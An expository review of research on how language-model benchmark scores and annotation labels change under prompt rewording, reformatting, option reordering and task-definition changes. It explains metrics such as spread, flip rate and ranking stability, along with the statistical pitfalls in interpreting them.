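# How stable language-model answers are when prompts, answer options and task definitions change: the methods of study and how they differ

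## What a perturbation study is and what it measures

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a text it receives, the prompt. Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Social scientists also use models to label news reports and social media posts. Both groups assume that the answer depends on the question and not on how it is laid out. A perturbation study tests this assumption by making a small deliberate change to a prompt (a perturbation), running the model again and comparing the answers.

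### The parts of a prompt, and why one score is not enough

A typical test prompt opens with an instruction, such as "choose the category that fits this note". The task definition states the rule for a correct answer, such as what counts as a protest. Some prompts then give a few solved examples. The prompt ends with the item, which is the question or text that the model must answer or label, and, in a multiple-choice test, the answer options. Researchers divide prompts slightly differently. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) treats the required output format as a separate part, while *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) splits each solved example into its input, its label and the short instruction beside it. The template is everything that stays the same from one item to the next, including the line breaks and the letters in front of the options.

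Evaluators usually run all of a benchmark's items, sometimes thousands, through one prompt template, though others would work equally well. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models from 2022 and 2023 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two common layouts. In the first, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. In the second, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first layout and 72.4% with the second. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give, while Llama-2-7B's barely changed. Mistral-7B therefore led Llama-2-7B by 7 points with the first layout and 30 with the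 second.

Each of these figures is one of many scores that the model could have received, and none is the true score. Published tables rarely include the others, so the differences become visible mostly when two organisations test the same model. For MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found 11 cases in which reports on the same model used different set-ups and gave clearly different scores.

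### Three expectations

Whether a changed answer is a fault depends on what the researcher changed. For example, a labelling task might have four options: protest, armed clash, election rally, and none of these. The item to label is "Dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay." The task definition says a protest is any public gathering where people make a demand, including pickets by striking workers, so the correct answer is protest.

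| Change to the prompt | What the model now sees | Correct answer | Expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded instruction | "Pick the category that matches the note" | Protest | Same answer |
| Reordered options | Protest moves from A to C | Protest (now C) | Same answer |
| Edited item | "Dozens of nurses called off a picket after a deal on staffing and pay" | None of these | Change in a known direction |
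| Replaced task definition | "Pickets by striking workers do not count" | None of these | A new rule decides |

Rewording the instruction and reordering the options are meaning-preserving changes because they don't change the correct answer. If the model answers "protest" to one version and "election rally" to the other, the researcher knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing which.

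When the researcher edits the item so that the picket never takes place, the model's answer should change to a particular option. A model that still answers "protest" has failed to account for the edit.

Replacing the task definition is easy to confuse with editing the item because both change the correct answer here, but the text about the nurses stays the same. The correct answer is "protest" under the old definition and "none of these" under the new one, and neither definition is a mistake. The example is based on a real case. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, included such pickets in its 2021 definition and excluded them in 2024. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three current models a note about such a picket under both definitions. All three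 included it under the 2021 definition and excluded it under the 2024 one, and the reason they gave was that the later definition excludes workers' pickets.

When a study changes the definition in the prompt, only some answers should change, because competing definitions agree on many items. A march against a new law, for example, is a protest under both definitions. The researcher therefore has to work out which answers should change before calling anything a failure. No answer should change when a prompt is merely reworded, so a lower count of changed answers is better. After a change of definition, however, a count near zero may mean that the model labels items by its own notion of a protest instead of the definition in the prompt.

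### Where the first two expectations come from

The idea of checking answers against each other is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for software whose output is hard to verify, such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that a route really is the shortest is impractical, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the program returns different distances for the two directions, it has a bug. Equal distances don't prove that the program is correct, since a program that always returned 7 would also pass. Similarly, a language model that labelled every text a protest would be perfectly stable, however many of those labels were wrong.

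*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language software with a toolkit named CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output, and its directional expectation tests make changes that should shift the output in a particular direction. Neither kind of test needs items with known answers. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the classification given by Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the service's score rose by more than the tolerance of 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

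Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit benchmark items by hand so that the correct answer would usually change. One item pairs a photograph with the sentence that two similar dogs are face to face in it. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. A model earns credit for consistency only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, performance was lower on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Contrast sets, unlike CheckList's two tests, need a human to supply the new correct answer. They also differ from adversarial examples, where an attacker looks for an edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a failure shows that the model has the boundary between answers in the wrong place, but a pass does not show that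 it has the boundary right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Many require an equivalent output when the input changes, some require a different output, and a few require a stronger one. For example, changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment. The paper's experiments changed only the text under analysis and kept the instruction fixed, so they did not test the effect of replacing the rule in the instruction.

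### Spread, flip rate and ranking stability

Spread is the gap between a model's best and worst scores over a set of prompt variants. If five wordings give scores of 68, 70, 71, 73 and 74, the spread is 6 points. Adding a variant can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads measured over five templates and over 300 are not comparable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread, which it calls the range, alongside the drop from the unmodified prompt to the worst variant. These two measures can differ. For example, averaged over six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B did no worse with its worst paraphrase than with the original wording, yet its best and worst scores were 2.37 points apart.

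Flip rate is the share of items whose answer differs between two prompts. It compares answers one by one, whereas spread compares totals. Published definitions vary, so flip rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly. It takes the questions that a model got right in their original wording and reports the share on which the model's majority answer over all wordings is wrong.

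Ranking stability is the degree to which models keep the same order by score when the prompt changes. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With six models, a single swap of neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models before and after each perturbation and found that the order changed in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a change in that figure, so the correlations are more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, the correlations averaged 0.87 to 0.91 after the mildest changes, such as extra spaces around punctuation. They averaged only 0.63 to 0.67, which indicates much more reshuffling than one swap, when quotation marks or blank lines surrounded the prompt.

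### Two prompts, one score

Suppose a model answers 100 items under two prompts that mean the same thing, and scores 70 both times.

| | Correct under prompt 2 | Incorrect under prompt 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct under prompt 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Incorrect under prompt 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The spread is zero, yet 20 answers changed between correct and incorrect, ten in each direction. The model was right under both prompts on only 60 items and under at least one of them on 80. The score difference is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of items, so here the gains and losses cancel. The flip rate counts both, plus any items on which the model moved from one wrong option to another. If that happened on 5 of the 20 items in the bottom row, the flip rate would be 25%. The narrower quantity that Faghih and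 colleagues use would be 10 out of 70, or 14%.

The scores alone are not enough to work out the figure of 20. Two scores of 70 are compatible with no changes in correctness or with as many as 60, if 30 answers go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

In published results, accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the options on 1,700 questions. GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and moved between wrong options 52 times. It therefore changed 170 choices, a flip rate of 10%, but its net gain was six questions, or about a third of a percentage point. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions for 13 models from 2025 and earlier. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, while up to 23% of questions received a different verdict. Choosing a prompt for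 its accuracy does not ensure stable answers either. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared candidate prompts for one medical labelling task on Llama 3 70B, and prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested whether altering a prompt affects a model's answers or whether the model is simply unsure and its answers vary from run to run. The study put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of each question and estimated the chance of a correct answer from 20 runs with the padding and 20 without. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points. After correction for sampling noise, its chance of a correct answer shifted by an average of 4.6 points per question, counting shifts in either direction, and the tenth of questions that lost most fell by an average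 of 26.2 points. Most questions moved little. Across the models tested, the tenth that gained most and the tenth that lost most made up 88.3% of the total change. Part of the movement is therefore a real effect of the prompt, though questions on which the model was already unsure tended to move more.

### Choices that every study has to make

Results depend heavily on what the researcher changes. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points under the worst word-level change (a category that includes typos) and 0.38 under the worst paraphrase. A claim that a model is robust to prompt changes therefore means little unless the researcher names the kind of change. It also matters whether the researcher alters the template, which changes every item in the same way, or rewrites each item separately.

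After making a change, researchers have to check that the meaning stayed the same. Reordering options is fairly safe, unless one of them reads "both A and B". Paraphrases are riskier. Faghih and colleagues had one language model confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second confirm that the two versions implied each other. Human annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement. Romanou and colleagues use a looser test, which requires only that the correct answer stays the same and that no information needed for it goes missing. A prompt with a typo can pass this test. Cho and colleagues' results show why the check matters. They reviewed 937 apparent faults by hand and judged only about 60% of them genuine. Most of the rest arose from the limits of the method, such as automatic edits that changed the meaning.

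A study that tests more variants can find more instability. Song and colleagues gave each of 1,700 questions in eight orders to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns probabilities over the options it receives. The model got 845 questions wrong in the original order, and its accuracy varied by no more than 1.5 points across the orders. But it got 1,076 questions wrong in at least one order, including some that it first got wrong in the eighth. A study with two orders would have missed many of these failures.

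Researchers also differ in how they read the output. Some have the model write a reply and use a program, or a second language model acting as judge, to decide whether it is correct. Others use log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option with the highest probability as the answer without generating a reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on a sample of MMLU, a four-option benchmark, in three configurations, but 21.1% in a fourth, which took the answer from the probabilities of the letters at the very start of a chat reply. Guessing would score about 25%, so the 21.1% reflects the reading method more than the model's ability.

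Finally, a flip rate needs a baseline. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they acknowledge that some of what they count as sensitivity to the prompt may be chance variation between runs. A study can estimate this variation by measuring the repeat floor, the share of answers that change when the identical prompt is run again. For a change of task definition, a more informative baseline is the share of answers that change when the definition is reworded but its rule stays the same. Mamaev and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B changed 39.5% of its labels on average when they swapped one definition of protest for another, compared with 5.6% when they only reworded a definition.

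## Experiments that reword or reformat the prompt

Researchers test the effect of a new wording or layout in two ways. Some collect variants that a user might plausibly write, run all of them and describe how the scores vary, which indicates how much variation users usually see. Others search for the variants with the highest and lowest scores and report the spread, which indicates how much scores can vary. The figures from a search are much larger, and readers can easily mistake them for typical variation.

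### Sampling new wordings of the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions but not the test items. They began with the original instructions for 25 tasks, made up of ten simple language exercises, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench Hard collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote, on average, more than 200 new versions of each instruction, either by rephrasing the original directly or by first describing the task and writing new instructions from that description. An annotator removed the faulty versions, which left about 240 per task for the simple exercises and 175 for the harder tasks. Up to 16 open models answered 100 items under each version. The study also included 14 more tasks and a smaller test of four OpenAI models, for a total of 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers.

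The ranking of the models depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings agree. It is 1 when every instruction gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple exercises and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder tasks. For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two valid instructions gave mostly opposite rankings. On one task, the model T0pp came first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another.

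Some of the largest effects came from tiny edits. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-Large's score by an average of 28 points and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 8% to 85% on a rhyming task when a colon replaced a comma. These are the most striking pairs of prompts from a very large pool, so they don't show how big the effect usually is.

One possible explanation for the unstable rankings was that some of the wordings had appeared in the models' training data. The 14 extra tasks addressed this by using 7 to 12 instructions each, all written by people after the models were trained. The rankings were unstable on these tasks too.

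Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of these scores depends on who will use it. A company building one fixed instruction into a product needs the best score, because it can pick the instruction that works best, while a developer who wants to know how well a model works with many users' phrasings needs the average. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming exercise, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best score, 0.74, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all instructions.

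All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the open ones are small by current standards, so the rankings are out of date. Researchers still use the method, which tests a model on many rewordings of a prompt to get a distribution of scores.

### Sampling new wordings of the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. To find out whether vocabulary or sentence structure matters more, they rewrote the test items instead of the instruction. The items came from three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test; SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions where a language model marks the replies out of 50.

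For the vocabulary test, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the structure test, a parser (a program that identifies subjects, objects and clauses) determined which grammatical changes a sentence allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and the Llama model then made one of those changes. Each of the 23 models answered every item in its original wording, in the synonym version and in the restructured version.

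| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, structure | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so 0.98 means two or three pairs swapped and 0.87 means about 16 did. These rankings are far more stable than those in the 2024 study, but the comparison is loose because the 23 models differ much more in ability.

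Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar words more than on an abstract grasp of language. Another explanation for the MMLU result is that the synonyms made the questions harder. One item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". Both originals are names of theories, and the rewriting model changed them despite instructions to keep technical terms. A psychology student would probably find the new version harder too.

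Several details of the results fit this explanation. All 19 models that scored 58% or more on the original MMLU lost between 7 and 10.2 points, and their order hardly changed, as would be expected from a harder exam. On SQuAD, where the rewriter had to leave the answer text in the passage untouched, synonyms lowered scores little more than changes of structure did. The structure changes also had fewer chances to lower scores, because they applied only to sentences that met certain grammatical conditions. None of this refutes Kostić and colleagues, because models that had memorised the benchmark's wording would also all lose a similar amount. Separating the explanations would require giving the reworded questions to people.

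The study also found that the relationship between model size and stability varied by benchmark. Larger models' scores tended to fall less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. Part of that correlation is a floor effect. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall.

### Larger samples

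Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) published *DOVE*, a collection of 250 million model answers for other researchers to analyse. For 7,800 items, they varied five features of the prompt at once: the wording of the instruction, the symbols that number the options, the separators between options, the order of the options, and whether the prompt contains five solved examples or none. The combinations give more than 6,500 versions of every item. The models were small and open, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

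In the most extreme result, OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99%. But one of the settings always puts the correct option first. A model that tends to choose the first option would score extremely well there even if it couldn't answer the questions, so much of this range is probably due to the order of the options and little of it to wording. The averages are more informative. When Habba and colleagues averaged over every other feature, changing the instruction alone moved Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8%. Adding solved examples made the scores steadier, but they still varied by more than 20% on all the benchmarks plotted.

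In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim that better prompts also produce steadier results. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus replied to every prompt, and Grok 4 Fast graded each reply from 1 to 100. For each group of eleven prompts, the researchers computed the mean grade and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the grades typically lie from their mean. Groups with higher means tended to have lower standard deviations, a relationship the researchers call a scaling law. A straight line through the data accounted for 70% of the variation in the means.

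The pattern is real but proves less than that name suggests. Each data point is a whole group of prompts for one task, so the comparison is between easy and hard tasks, not between good and bad wordings of the same task. The scale also produces some of the correlation, because replies can't score above 100. A single failure, whatever its cause, both lowers the average and raises the variation. If all eleven replies to an instruction get 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them fails and gets 35, the mean drops to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16.

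In a more direct test, Xie and colleagues built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, and compared the original and revised prompts on six kinds of task. The standard deviation of the grades fell on all six, for example from 12.96 to 7.73 for writing code. The mean grade rose on four but fell from 78.85 to 72.55 for creative writing and slightly for health questions, so on those two tasks the grades became more consistent but lower. The additions also narrow the task. In one example, a request to sort a list becomes a request for a particular sorting method, and replies to a narrower request will be more alike.

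Results also depend on which part of the reply a study compares. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read. They ran each of four prompt wordings three times to compare the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs. The chosen category mostly stayed the same, but the format did not. Llama 3 8B produced readable JSON in 94.7% of replies to the base prompt and only 14.8% of replies to one paraphrase, while Mistral 7B stayed between 96% and 98% throughout. An automatic marker that accepts only valid JSON would therefore record a large drop in Llama 3's classification accuracy, even if its chosen categories had not changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) goes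 further and argues that scoring rules create much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature.

### Searching for the best and worst layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the task, keeping its wording the same. Their method, FormatSpread, generates layouts with a grammar, then uses a search procedure to estimate how much performance varies across them without running every layout on every item.

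The grammar treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. It can change the separator, put the descriptor in capitals, change the space or line break between fields, and number the options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. It can't replace "Passage" with "Text", since that would change the wording. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would write. If the original uses the same separator in two places, both change together, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

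Even this small set of choices generates too many layouts to test in full. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to decide which ones are worth more coins. Each layout is a machine, and a coin is a small batch of test items. Their procedure, Thompson sampling, runs as follows:

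1. Draw a set of layouts from the grammar, for example 320.
2. For each layout, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. If the model has answered S of N items correctly so far, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α + S and β + N − S, where α and β express the starting assumption.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the layout with the highest value.
4. Run that layout on a batch of items that are new to it, say 20, and update S and N.
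5. Repeat until half of the budget is gone. Then spend the other half looking for the worst layout, picking the lowest value each time and keeping everything learned so far.

A layout with few results has a wide distribution, so the value drawn from it is sometimes the highest, and the layout gets another batch. A layout that has done badly on many items almost never gets one, so the budget goes mostly to layouts that could still rank highest. With 320 layouts and a budget of 51,200 answers, the procedure came within 1 point of the true gap, while spreading the same budget evenly came within 4 points.

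The researchers took chains of three prompt layouts, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about a third of cases, as it would if the order were random. Layouts similar to a good one are no better than other layouts, so improving a layout step by step would not have worked.

On 53 classification tasks, each tested with ten random layouts, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across models and numbers of solved examples. With 320 layouts, the median gap was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest gaps were 87.6 and 56.2. In a task that required naming the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B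 differed by at least 2 points under one layout, the order reversed by at least 2 points under another about 14% of the time.

These models are from 2022 and 2023, so the numbers are also out of date. The experiment is still a very good example of how to control for everything except layout, because for each task, all layouts used the same solved examples and the same test items in the same order.

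### Searching for the worst wording

PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues first released in 2023 as PromptBench, uses a method borrowed from computer security. Its attacks change the instruction and leave the item intact. The tasks are ordinary ones, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacks are designed only to make the model get them wrong. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026), which builds a harder test on the same approach, lists among these attacks DeepWordBug, which introduces typos; TextFooler, which swaps words; and CheckList and StressTest, which work on whole sentences. Kostić and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Zhu and colleagues found attacks on words the most damaging.

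Mizrahi and colleagues point out that an attack study takes the benchmark's original instruction as the standard and measures how much worse the model does on damaged versions, whereas their own sampling approach treats the original as one wording among many. In an attack study, the score on the original can therefore look like the model's real level of ability, when the wording may just be a lucky one. In the OpenAI part of their study, the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

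Prompt changes can lower accuracy even when they aren't designed to. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) applied random perturbations, and accuracy fell by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano, 22.3% for a Gemini model and 35.68% for Gemma 2 2B. A newer model can therefore still lose accuracy, though random disruption is a harsher test than mild rewording.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for the worst wording of each individual query. The researchers took a small set of open-ended queries and wrote ten paraphrases of each, which gave eleven prompts per query with the original. With so few prompts, they could run all of them instead of searching for the extremes. An evaluator estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference model's reply. The researchers recorded the highest and lowest of the eleven results for each query, then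 averaged the highs and the lows separately over all queries.

The gap for Llama-2-70B-chat was 45.48 points, with an average low of 9.38%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to answer more consistently, cites these figures as evidence that increasing model size does not solve the problem. The 9.38% is the model's average score when the worst of eleven wordings is chosen every time, and no single prompt produced it.

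The average gap between each item's best and worst results is always at least as large as the gap between whole templates, as Sadrieh shows. Suppose template A works on the first of two items and fails on the second, and template B does the reverse. Both templates score 50%, so the gap between them is zero, but the gap between best and worst on each item is 100 points. The best template's average can't exceed the average of each item's best result, and the worst template's average can't fall below the average of each item's worst. FormatSpread's 87.6 points and Cao and colleagues' 45.48 are therefore different quantities, and comparing them isn't a valid way to rank the models.

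Sadrieh computed the item-by-item gap and the gap between whole templates for four models on eleven datasets. On average, the gap between whole templates was 54% smaller. He attributes the difference to an interaction between templates and items, in which a wording that suits one item does not suit another. That is plausible, but chance produces the same pattern. If every answer had an even chance of being right, almost every item would get both right and wrong answers across ten templates, yet the templates' average scores would be nearly equal.

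### Why the gap grows with the number of variants

Suppose that a set of templates are all equally good, and that their measured scores differ only by chance. There will still be a best and a worst, and the distance between them will grow as the researcher adds templates. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected distance in standard deviations is

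E(range) = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx,

where n is the number of templates and Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. The formula looks worse than it is. A point x lies between the lowest and the highest score unless all n scores fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, or all fall above it, which has probability (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ. Both probabilities shrink as n grows, so the range covers more and more of the line.

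The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is about 3.1 standard deviations. The size of the standard deviation in percentage points depends on whether all templates use the same items. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20, where any small change can tip the answer. Its expected score is 70%. If each template had its own random set of 100 items from a large pool with this mix, some templates would get easier items than others, and the standard deviation would be about 4.6 points. If all templates use the same 100 items, differences in difficulty affect every score equally, so only the randomness in the 20 uncertain items remains and the standard deviation is about 2.2 points.

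| Equally good templates | Expected gap in standard deviations | Expected gap in points, same 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 320 | 5.8 | 13 |

A study could report a gap of 13 points between templates that do not differ in quality. Setting the model to give the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated would not prevent this. Each flipped answer would then be an effect of the wording on that item. But if the wording randomly changes the answers to items the model is unsure about, the best template on one set of 100 items has no advantage on the next 100.

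The same arithmetic can also support a finding. FormatSpread's datasets have 1,000 items each, the same for all layouts. Even if the model answered every item by coin toss, each layout's score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best and worst of ten equally good layouts would differ by about 4.9 points. The median spread was 7.5 points, so the layouts did matter. With 320 layouts, coin tossing would produce a spread of about 9.2 points, provided each score covers all the items. Llama-2-70B's spread of 17.1 points is far above that. GPT-3.5's spread of 6.4 points is below it, although chance could explain all of it only if about half of the items were coin tosses. Sclar and colleagues also saw the spread grow with the number of layouts in their own data, where going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

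For Llama-2-70B-chat, Sadrieh reports both the gap of 45.48 points and the standard deviation across prompts, 0.156, or 15.6 points. The gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation, close to the 3.2 times expected from eleven draws from a normal distribution, so it adds almost no information to the standard deviation. The scores vary widely across prompts, but there is no sign of an unusually bad prompt. Neither figure shows how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from chance in the reply or in the evaluator's verdict.

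Luck also affects which prompt scores highest. Habba and colleagues compared ways of choosing a good prompt from limited data. Picking the prompt with the highest score so far did worse than picking the best value of each feature separately, and became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. The score for a feature value, such as Roman numerals, is an average over many prompts, so it depends less on luck than a single prompt's top score. Mizrahi and colleagues accordingly advise developers to check the winning instruction on fresh items.

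### Whether the meaning stayed the same

Studies differ a lot in how carefully they check that a new prompt still asks for the same thing.

| Study | Source of the variants | Check on the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sclar and colleagues | Hand-built grammar | The grammar can change only layout, capitals and numbering |
| Habba and colleagues | The researchers | They wrote and verified 13 instructions per dataset |
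| Mizrahi and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One person read every paraphrase, and a second read 375 |
| Maiti and Chowdhury | The researchers | All versions keep the same categories, output fields and limits |
| Kostić and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Rules in the rewriting prompt, with no human review described |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rules in the rewriting prompt |

Xie and colleagues' variants are the furthest from plain paraphrase. Some add paragraphs of irrelevant history or fiction, some add typos, and some use words such as "roughly" to make the request vaguer, which permits different replies.

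In Mizrahi and colleagues' human check, 90% of the automatic paraphrases were valid for the simple exercises and 84% for the harder tasks. They then ranked the models with and without the faulty paraphrases, got almost the same order, and concluded that manual checking is unnecessary. That conclusion holds for rankings by average or best score, but not for the worst case. If 10% of 200 paraphrases are faulty, the lowest score will tend to come from one of the 20 faulty prompts. Manually checking the prompts that produced extreme scores therefore matters more when a study relies on those scores.

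A paraphrase can also make a task easier or harder while keeping its meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, trained models to rephrase instructions and found average gains of 6.0% to 6.4% on writing titles, completing texts and summarising. Wahle also stresses that whether two sentences mean the same thing depends on context. "We met at the club" and "we met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is not a sports club. A rewriting model given only the question may lack the context to determine which kind of club is meant.

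One way to largely avoid the problem is to make only very limited changes. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes either the characters' names in school maths problems or the way numbers are written, for example "$5" to "5 dollars". It excludes any pair in which the change introduced an ambiguity, leaving 677 pairs. However, such a study covers very little of the variety in how people write.

### Two readings of the worst case

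Sclar and colleagues argue that users need to know the range from best to worst results across prompt layouts. An ordinary person might choose any of their layouts without trying to trick the model, and would have no way of knowing whether the choice was a good one. For a sensitive task such as detecting stereotypes, a single published accuracy figure doesn't show how badly the system might do. The argument is strongest when a whole project uses one template. If a research team labels 10,000 news reports with one prompt, every label depends on that one choice.

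However, the worst case may be very rare. If all 320 layouts are equally likely, only one user in 320 gets the worst one. Cao and colleagues' average low is much rarer, because it requires getting the worst wording on every query. With eleven equally likely wordings, the chance of picking the worst one five times in a row is 1 in 161,051. Someone who sends many different requests to a chatbot will get close to average performance. People who build products can also test a few prompts and avoid the bad ones, and Sclar and colleagues accept that choosing a single layout that works well is valid for them. Newer models may also be less sensitive to rewording, as Claude Opus 4.5's very small loss under paraphrase in Brittlebench suggests.

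The word "bound" is also too strong for what these studies measure, because a twelfth prompt could score lower than the lowest of the eleven tested. A percentile is more useful for most purposes. The score that 95% of plausible prompts exceed indicates roughly how bad an unlucky choice would be, and testing more prompts makes the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it. Estimating it requires deciding which prompts are plausible and how often people would write them, and none of these studies has data on that.

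## Experiments that reorder, relabel or replace answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question leaves little doubt that the question still means the same thing, because the wording doesn't change. The exceptions are questions with options that refer to other options, such as "all of the above". In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) checked three MMLU subjects by hand and rewrote the affected questions. Order also matters in opinion questionnaires, but those have no correct answers to compare responses with.

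### Best and worst orders

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions with three to five options. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. The smallest and largest gaps came from the same set of logic puzzles. GPT-4's gap there was 13.1 points, although it scored 92.3% with the original order. InstructGPT scored 64.0% with the original order, 24.6% with the worst orders and 98.7% with the best.

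The researchers picked the order separately for each question, knowing the correct answer, so 98.7% is the share of puzzles that InstructGPT solved in at least one order, and 24.6% is the share it solved in all of them. As with Cao and colleagues' gap for paraphrases, no single version of the test produced either extreme. A program that always answered "A" would have a gap of 100 points by this method, even though its accuracy would barely change between random shuffles of a long test.

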